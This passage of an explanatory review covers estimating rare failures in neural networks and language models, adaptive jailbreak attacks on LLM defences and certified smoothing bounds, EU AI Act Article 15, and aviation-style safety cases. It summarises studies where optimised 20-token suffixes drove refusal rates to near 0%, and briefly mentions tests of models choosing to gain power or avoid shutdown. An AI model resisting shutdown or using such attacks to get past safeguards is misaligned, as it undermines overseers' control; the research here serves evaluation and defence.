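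Each method could then run the model only about 65,000 times. Two methods used importance sampling. ITGIS raises the probability of individual input tokens that favour the target, while MHIS takes a random walk through whole inputs, so it can account for combinations of tokens. The other two methods do not search for an input that produces the target. Gaussian Logit Difference fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, much as RoMA does for image classifiers. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) splits each recorded activation, the list of internal numbers just before the output, into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. This produces 4.3 billion artificial activations from 65,000 recorded ones, on the assumption that the two parts are independent.

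The table gives the average loss, where lower is better. The loss is about five times as large for an estimate ten times too low as for one ten times too high.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, single tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
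| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling performed best, with the random walk doing best on the largest model, where combinations of tokens probably matter more. But even the lowest loss, 1.48, is what a method would score if all its estimates were about four times too low, or eleven times too high. QLD improved with more samples, then levelled off above the importance samplers' loss, which suggests that its independence assumption is the cause.

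Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods like QLD because importance sampling has to find failures to estimate their probability. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. Nobody can find an input that produces a given code, but the probability of that code is easy to calculate. The example also shows that a violation rate measures security when no search for a failure works better than random tries, because the formula 1 − (1 − p)^N then applies to every attacker. Nothing guarantees that ordinary neural networks meet this condition, and the success of guided search in these experiments is evidence that they don't.

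The experiments differ greatly from chat services. The inputs don't resemble text that people write, and the failure is a single output token, which a developer could simply filter out. Wu and Hilton acknowledge these limits and suggest using a judge model to turn a property such as "writes buggy code" into a formal test.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object to how Wu and Hilton's comparison treated estimates of zero. Importance sampling often finds no examples for the rarest tokens, so it estimates their probability as zero, which makes the loss infinite. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's outputs with a curve fitted to the true rates, which nobody would have in practice. Parulekar and Liu instead use a loss that stays finite at zero and lets the tester choose how much more heavily to penalize underestimates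 than overestimates.

They also apply multi-level splitting, previously used on images, to the model's activations, which can be changed in small steps, unlike words. Their sampler needs a formula for the distribution of activations, so they fit one, and any error in the fit affects the estimate. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized roughly equally, the method beat QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. QLD could win when underestimates were penalized much more heavily, because it tends to overestimate. Someone auditing for a catastrophic failure may sensibly prefer QLD for that reason.

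### Forecasting from a small test

A language model can receive millions of times as many queries in deployment as in testing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict the worst of these queries from a test in which nothing went wrong. They start from a query's elicitation probability, the probability that an answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Two queries that both failed to produce a harmful answer may have elicitation probabilities of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻²⁰, a difference that a pass-or-fail result doesn't record. For one fixed output text, they can compute this probability directly from the model's token probabilities, without sampling any answers.

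The forecast uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. Jones and colleagues assume that −log Q(n) falls as a power of n, so plotting it against n on logarithmic axes gives a straight line. They fit this line to the ten highest values in the test and extend it to larger n.

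Suppose that one query in 100 has a failure probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a failure probability of at least 10⁻⁵. The magnitude of the exponent falls from 6 to 5, so the forecast multiplies it by 5/6 for each further tenfold increase in n. This gives 4.17 for one query in 10,000 and 3.47 for one in 100,000, where the forecast failure probability is 10^(−3.47), or about 0.0003. If query i fails with probability pᵢ, the chance of at least one failure in n queries is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which is the repeated-attempts formula with a different rate for each attempt.

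One study tested an extreme-value method on requests for information about 19 dangerous substances, using 100,000 machine-written queries for each substance and four models from 2024. It used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability that any single query among 10,000 to 90,000 would elicit the information. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. However, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, which fits a log-normal distribution to all the sampled queries, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

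Forecasts of how many queries would exceed a given elicitation probability had average errors of 0.8 orders of magnitude, against 3.3 to 4.0 for the simpler method. In another experiment, a model answered multiple-choice questions about actions such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown, under many different system prompts (standing instructions from the developer). Forecasts of the highest probability of the bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that multiple-choice answers may not reflect what a model does when it acts freely.

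The largest gap tested was three orders of magnitude, but a forecast for a service with billions of queries relies on the line holding much further out. The line is also fitted to only ten points. The forecast assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, which excludes people who adapt their queries to the model. The adversaries in the experiment mean harm but do not adapt, so they count as random nature under the reasoning that Gilmer and colleagues apply to spam.

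### Attackers who know the defence

In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested defences against an attacker who adapts to them. They used 50 harmful requests and three models with various defences, including a filter for suspicious prompts and added safety instructions. The attacker could append 20 tokens to each request. With Llama-3-8B, four deterministic defences kept the refusal rate between 82% and 100% against six attacks prepared without access to the defence. When the attacker could optimise against the complete defended system, the rate fell to 0% for all four. Across the three models, it fell to 0% for eleven of the twelve combinations of model and defence, and to 2% for the other.

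Chen and colleagues identify refusals by searching for fixed phrases, so an answer that contains none of them is not necessarily harmful. They also note that real attackers usually know less than the attackers in their study, so the deterministic defences may still be useful against them.

Defences that randomly mask or replace parts of the prompt kept 62% to 88% in the same test. Chen and colleagues do not trust these figures, because randomness can make failures harder for the attacker to find without removing them. They therefore also compute a lower bound.

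The bound applies to a detector that makes many noisy copies of a prompt, for example by masking each token with probability β, and flags the prompt as harmful if the share of copies that look harmful exceeds a threshold τ. Let p_A be that share for the original request. The bound limits how low the share can fall when an attacker changes d tokens.

Chen and colleagues treat this as a knapsack problem. Each possible noisy copy z is an item whose weight is the probability of getting z from the original request and whose value is the probability of getting z from the altered one. The detector's flagged copies have a total weight of p_A. In the worst case, they are the set with that weight and the smallest total value. If items can be split, packing the knapsack in order of value per unit of weight, lowest first, finds this set. The Neyman–Pearson argument behind randomized smoothing uses the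 same ordering, and with Gaussian noise the knapsack gives the same result.

For masking there are only two kinds of item. Let β = 0.1 and d = 2. In 1% of copies the mask hides both changed tokens, and these copies are equally likely from either prompt. In the other 99% at least one of the two original tokens is still visible, so the altered prompt can never produce them and their value is zero. The pessimist packs the worthless 99% first. If p_A is 99.5%, the remaining 0.5% must come from copies that both prompts share, so the detector still flags at least 0.5% of the altered prompt's copies. If p_A is 98%, nothing is guaranteed. In general the share stays above

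p_A − (1 − β^d),

which is the bound from the malware certificate with masking in place of deletion.

A majority vote would certify nothing here, because β^d is only 0.1 for a single changed token at β = 0.1. Chen and colleagues set τ at 0.0046%, the same threshold as in the meme filter. Even if a million copies all agree, the certificate then covers at most four changed tokens at β = 0.1 and seven at β = 0.25. They report that raising τ to 10% reduces the average certificate to zero. They chose the threshold using ordinary prompts, but say this does not independently measure how often the filter would block harmless questions.

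With GPT-4o as the detector and random replacement instead of masking, the average certificate was 2.02 tokens. This is close to the useful maximum for such short requests. According to annotations by Chen and colleagues, a request stays harmful under any change of up to 2.12 tokens on average, and larger changes can remove the harm. The certificates fall further short of this limit on longer texts. When Chen and colleagues repeated each request five times, the annotated limit rose to 14.6 tokens, while the best certificate for Llama-3-8B was 6.84.

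In a separate test with room for added text, the certificates at β = 0.25 covered substitutions of about 6.5 tokens, but not arbitrary text of that length being added to the prompt. The attack that left the randomised defences at 62% to 88% used 20 tokens, so the certificates do not show how much of that resistance would survive a better search for attacks.

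## How EU law and safety engineering separate accidents from attacks

Article 15 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure, and it covers accidents and attacks in separate paragraphs. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants and AI safety components in medical devices. Companies that sell such systems in the EU will have to satisfy regulators, whereas the developer of a chat service can largely decide for itself how many rare failures to accept. Aviation regulators also handle accidents and attacks through separate engineering processes.

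### Two paragraphs of Article 15

Paragraph 1 of Article 15, available in full on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. Paragraph 4 covers accidents, requiring systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies inside the system or in its environment, particularly those that arise from contact with people or other systems. It gives backups and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this.

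Paragraph 5 requires systems to be "resilient" when unauthorised third parties try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The attacks it lists include poisoned training data and adversarial examples, described as inputs designed to make the model err. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) match paragraph 4 to what machine-learning researchers call non-adversarial robustness, and paragraph 5 to adversarial robustness.

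A provider would most naturally show compliance with paragraph 4 by estimating how often its system fails under a realistic model of the conditions of use, and by testing the backups. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) matches resilience to stress testing, drift detection (monitoring whether the incoming data have changed) and chaos engineering (deliberately injecting faults into a production-like system). All three are useful, but a provider could carry them out without estimating how often its system fails.

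For paragraph 5, a provider could report attacks by testers who know the defence, or a certificate for a perturbation set that matches what a real attacker can change. A low failure rate under noise is very weak evidence, as the CIFAR-10 networks with 0.0% accuracy under AutoAttack show. Paragraph 5 requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks, so evidence about monitoring and limits on repeated queries counts too. It does not require proof that no violation exists. "Shall be resilient" sounds stricter than "as resilient as possible", but the next sentence requires only solutions appropriate to the circumstances and the risks.

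The legal line depends on who causes the problem and why. The statistical line depends on whether the input was chosen in response to the network, and the two do not always coincide:

| Cause | Paragraph of Article 15 | Does the input depend on the network? |
|---|---|---|
| Poor scans of paper CVs | 4 | No |
| A trick phrase that applicants copy into CVs, whatever software reads them | 5 | No |
| Hidden text that an applicant has tuned on a copy of the software | 5 | Yes |
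| An honest applicant who tries several layouts and keeps the one that scores highest | Unclear | Yes |

The copied phrase is like a spam message that never changes. The law treats the phrase as an attack, but a provider can measure how often it works.

### What legal scholars find unclear

Nolte and colleagues point to a clash between Article 15(5) and the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019. The 2019 act defines a cyber threat as any potential circumstance, event or action that could harm a system, which is broad enough to include a flood in a data centre. Article 15(5) covers only deliberate attacks, so a provider who applied the older definition to Article 15 would treat some accidents as cybersecurity issues.

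The meaning of "robustness" also varies. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), in its section on misuse, uses the word for a system's ability to keep working when users or third parties deliberately try to get around its safeguards. This is close to what Article 15 calls "cybersecurity" in paragraph 5, although the article uses "robustness" in paragraph 4. The paper's meaning is also wider than paragraph 5, which mentions unauthorised third parties but not users. Article 15 does not settle whether a paying customer who talks a chatbot out of its safety rules is an unauthorised third party, a question that matters a great deal for language models.

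*Lost in Vagueness* (2025) concludes that the definition of robustness and the provisions around it are insufficiently specified. It also cites the Act's definition of risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. This definition suits accidents, because a tester can try to estimate their probability. But the probability of an attack depends on whether somebody wants to attack, and it can rise suddenly when a working method appears online.

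Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no numerical threshold, so providers have to find one elsewhere. Which threshold applies is one of the compliance questions in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026). Recital 74, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, ties the appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity to the system's purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". Article 15(2) tells the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness but does not mention cybersecurity.

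### Draft standards and later dates

Harmonised standards are supposed to fill these gaps. According to the Council of the EU's *Harmonised standards in support of AI Act*, a company that follows them may presume that its system meets the Act's requirements. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing these standards, and they have also separated accidents from attacks. One working group drafted prEN 18229-2 on accuracy and robustness, which is described in the *AI trustworthiness framework* entry from DIN, the German standards body, and another group drafted prEN 18282 on cybersecurity.

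CEN and CENELEC published the cybersecurity draft, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), for comment in May 2026. Its table of contents lists clauses on adversarial testing, assumptions about what the attacker knows, red-team tests (in which testers play the attacker) and acceptance criteria. These topics suit a worst-case claim, since a failed attack means little unless the tester says what the attacker knew. Comments on the robustness draft closed on 6 January 2026, according to ISS, the Serbian standards institute. The ISS entry does not mark that draft as cited in the EU's Official Journal, and a standard gives the presumption of conformity only after that citation.

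The standards are late. In October 2025 the two bodies adopted an exceptional package of measures to speed them up, which they announced in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The delay is also one of the reasons that the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives for postponing the high-risk duties, including Article 15. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The new dates, which the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms, are:

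- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and biometric identification
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that Annex I covers, such as medical devices

Systems on the market before these dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The Omnibus also adds a rule that a system counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it meets the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. The preamble limits this to requirements that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers, so the rule should not help with adversarial examples if the declaration omits them. Paragraph 4 has no equivalent rule.

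Cars and aircraft fall under Section B of Annex I, which leaves most regulation to each sector's own rules. Article 15 therefore doesn't directly bind the maker of a road-sign classifier for cars. For aviation, the Omnibus requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes rules on AI safety components.

### Aviation's two processes

European and American rules for large aeroplanes require that any catastrophic failure condition, meaning one that would typically destroy the aircraft and kill many of those on board, be "extremely improbable". European guidance on the rule, AMC 25.1309, defines this as a probability of about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less, a figure based on accident statistics. Serious accidents had historically happened about once per million flight hours, and aircraft systems had caused about a tenth of them, so 10⁻⁷ per hour was a reasonable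 target for all system failures together. The regulators then assumed, arbitrarily by their own account, that an aeroplane has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and divided the target equally among them to get 10⁻⁹ for each.

An average failure rate describes sabotage poorly. A separate specification, published in Europe as ED-202A and in the United States as DO-326A, sets out a security process for what it calls intentional unauthorised electronic interaction. Engineers take the dangerous failure conditions from the safety assessment, then ask how an attacker could cause each one and what would hinder the attack. They judge an attack by what it requires, such as equipment, preparation and access, instead of assigning it an hourly rate. EU law makes a similar division. Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/203, listed in *Civil aviation personnel* by Latvia's Civil Aviation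 Agency, is a separate act on information-security risks that could affect aviation safety.

Redundancy shows why accidents and attacks need different analyses. Three identical flight computers protect well against random wear, because the chance that all three fail in the same hour is tiny. But a malicious message that crashes one will crash the others too, because they are identical.

Ross Anderson and Roger Needham described this difference in their 1995 essay *Programming Satan's Computer*, which is about cryptographic protocols, the exchanges of messages that computers use to prove identity or agree on keys. They wrote that ordinary engineers program Murphy's computer, where things go wrong by bad luck. The designer of a security protocol has to assume that an opponent controls the network, can read, alter and replay messages, and will do so at the worst possible moment. Anderson and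 Needham hoped that lessons from designing against an opponent would also help engineers deal with bad luck. Results from the image classifiers support this to some extent, since training against PGD attacks also reduced failures in noise.

### From one frame to one hour

Aviation states its limits per hour, but researchers usually report a network's violation rate per input. Suppose that a camera takes 30 frames a second and that the network misreads one frame in a million. An hour has 30 × 3,600 = 108,000 frames, so the expected number of errors is

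108,000 × 10⁻⁶ = 0.108 per hour,

or about one every nine hours. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in a given hour is 10.2%. To get down to 10⁻⁹ errors per hour, the network could misread only about one frame in 10¹⁴.

The average of 0.108 holds whether or not the errors are independent, as long as 10⁻⁶ is the right error rate for the frames the camera records. Independence affects how the errors are spread out. At 50 km/h a car moves less than half a metre between frames, so two successive frames show nearly the same sign in the same light through the same dirty lens. Sensor noise differs from frame to frame, but most of the picture barely changes, so a network that misreads one frame is likely to misread the next.

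Whether errors are independent makes a big difference to a car that acts only when three frames in a row agree. With independent errors, three successive misreadings would happen about once in a billion years of driving. If instead a misread frame is followed by another 90% of the time, with the overall rate still one in a million, errors come in runs. A new run starts on one frame in ten million, or 0.0108 times an hour, and 81% of runs last at least three frames. The car therefore acts on a wrong reading 0.0087 times an hour, about once in 114 hours. The per-frame rate is the same in both cases, so an engineer cannot work out from it alone how much the three-frame rule helps.

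An attacker deliberately makes errors more dependent across frames. Eykholt and colleagues' stickers caused misclassification in most drive-by frames, so a vote over frames would usually confirm the wrong label. A per-frame error rate under noise cannot be converted into an hourly rate of successful attacks.

An engineer can avoid some of the trouble by counting encounters with signs instead of frames. If a car passes 20 signs an hour and settles on the wrong reading for one in 100,000, it makes 2 × 10⁻⁴ wrong decisions an hour. A map that catches 99% of the misreadings lowers the rate to 2 × 10⁻⁶, and if one in ten of the remaining errors is dangerous, the rate of dangerous errors is 2 × 10⁻⁷ an hour. But the map has to catch 99% of the signs the network misreads, and road works can put unusual temporary signs in places where the map is out of date. The rest of the system also adds failures,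 such as a broken camera, a detector that never finds the sign, or a planner that ignores a correct reading.

### Why testing cannot show one failure in a billion hours

A tester who runs the whole system instead of calculating its failure rate needs about 3 × 10⁹ hours without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is at most 10⁻⁹ per hour (by the rule of three). That is about 340,000 years, or 34 years with 10,000 aircraft flying day and night. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 × 10⁹ hours, and strictly, a change to the software restarts the count.

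Ricky Butler and George Finelli made the case in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also rejected the shortcut of having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote. Modest reliability in each version would give extreme reliability for the group if the versions failed independently. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, and measuring how often the versions fail together takes about as much testing as the original claim did. The vote over video frames has the same weakness.

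Simulation moves the difficulty from testing the network to validating the simulator. Three billion hours of video contain about 3 × 10¹⁴ frames. At one millisecond per frame, 10,000 processors could run the network on all of them in about a year, but the result would apply only to the simulator's roads and weather. Showing that the simulator produces rare dangerous situations as often as the world does, to within one event in a billion hours, would again take billions of hours of observation. Estimators such as multi-level splitting have the same limit, because they reduce the number of network runs but take the input model as given.

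Safety engineers combine tests with other evidence. The aircraft software standard DO-178C bases how rigorously developers must specify, review and test a program on how bad its failure would be, and it states that meeting a given level of rigor does not imply a failure rate. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related control systems, does set failure rates, and its strictest level for continuously operating systems is between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour. Zhao describes both standards as setting reliability metrics and risk thresholds, which is right only for IEC 61508.

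### The operational profile in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Zhao explains how a violation rate could become part of one. He insists that safety is a property of the whole system, including its backups and human supervisors, so a figure for the network alone is never a safety claim. His division between security and safety claims matches the one between paragraphs 5 and 4 of Article 15.

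An engineer following his guide first chooses a metric for the system as a whole. A system that works continuously, such as flight control software, needs a failure rate per hour. One that waits for a signal, such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear plant, needs a probability of failure per demand. The engineer then sets an acceptable level and works out what it implies for the network. The test inputs and perturbations have to follow the operational profile, and the size of the perturbations has to come from the system's specification. An output counts as a "violation" only if it would make the system fail.

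The profile enters as a weighted average. One method that Zhao describes divides the input space into cells and estimates each cell's share of real use from data. Suppose that a car meets 80% of its signs in clear daylight, 15% at night and 5% in fog, and misreads one in 100,000, one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 respectively. The probability of failure per sign is

0.80 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.15 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.05 × 10⁻³ = 7.3 × 10⁻⁵.

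Signs in fog make up a twentieth of all signs but more than two thirds of the failures, so a small error in their estimated share would distort the result. The profile therefore needs as much evidence as the violation rates do. The distribution of perturbations within each cell may also be unknown.

Zhao also wants the uncertainty carried through to the final claim. Suppose that testers see no failures in 3,000 signs from each of the three cells. Each cell's failure rate then has an upper bound of 0.1% with 95% confidence. But each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, which guarantees only 85% confidence that all three hold and that the weighted average is below 0.1%. Restoring 95% confidence for the whole raises the bounds to 0.14%. Drawing the same 9,000 signs straight from the profile would support a bound of 0.03%, but only for that mix of conditions, while the bounds for separate cells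 can be reweighted for a foggier route.

Zhao considers it an open research question how to turn evidence about a network rigorously into a claim about a system, and says that for now engineers must model each case separately. He thinks it is harder to carry the uncertainties through the reliability model than to obtain them. Research on probabilistic robustness has dealt mostly with image classifiers and largely lacks definitions that suit generative models and systems with several kinds of input. He also asks for case studies that follow one system from the tests of its network to its safety claim, which would need specialists in machine learning, reliability and the application to work together.
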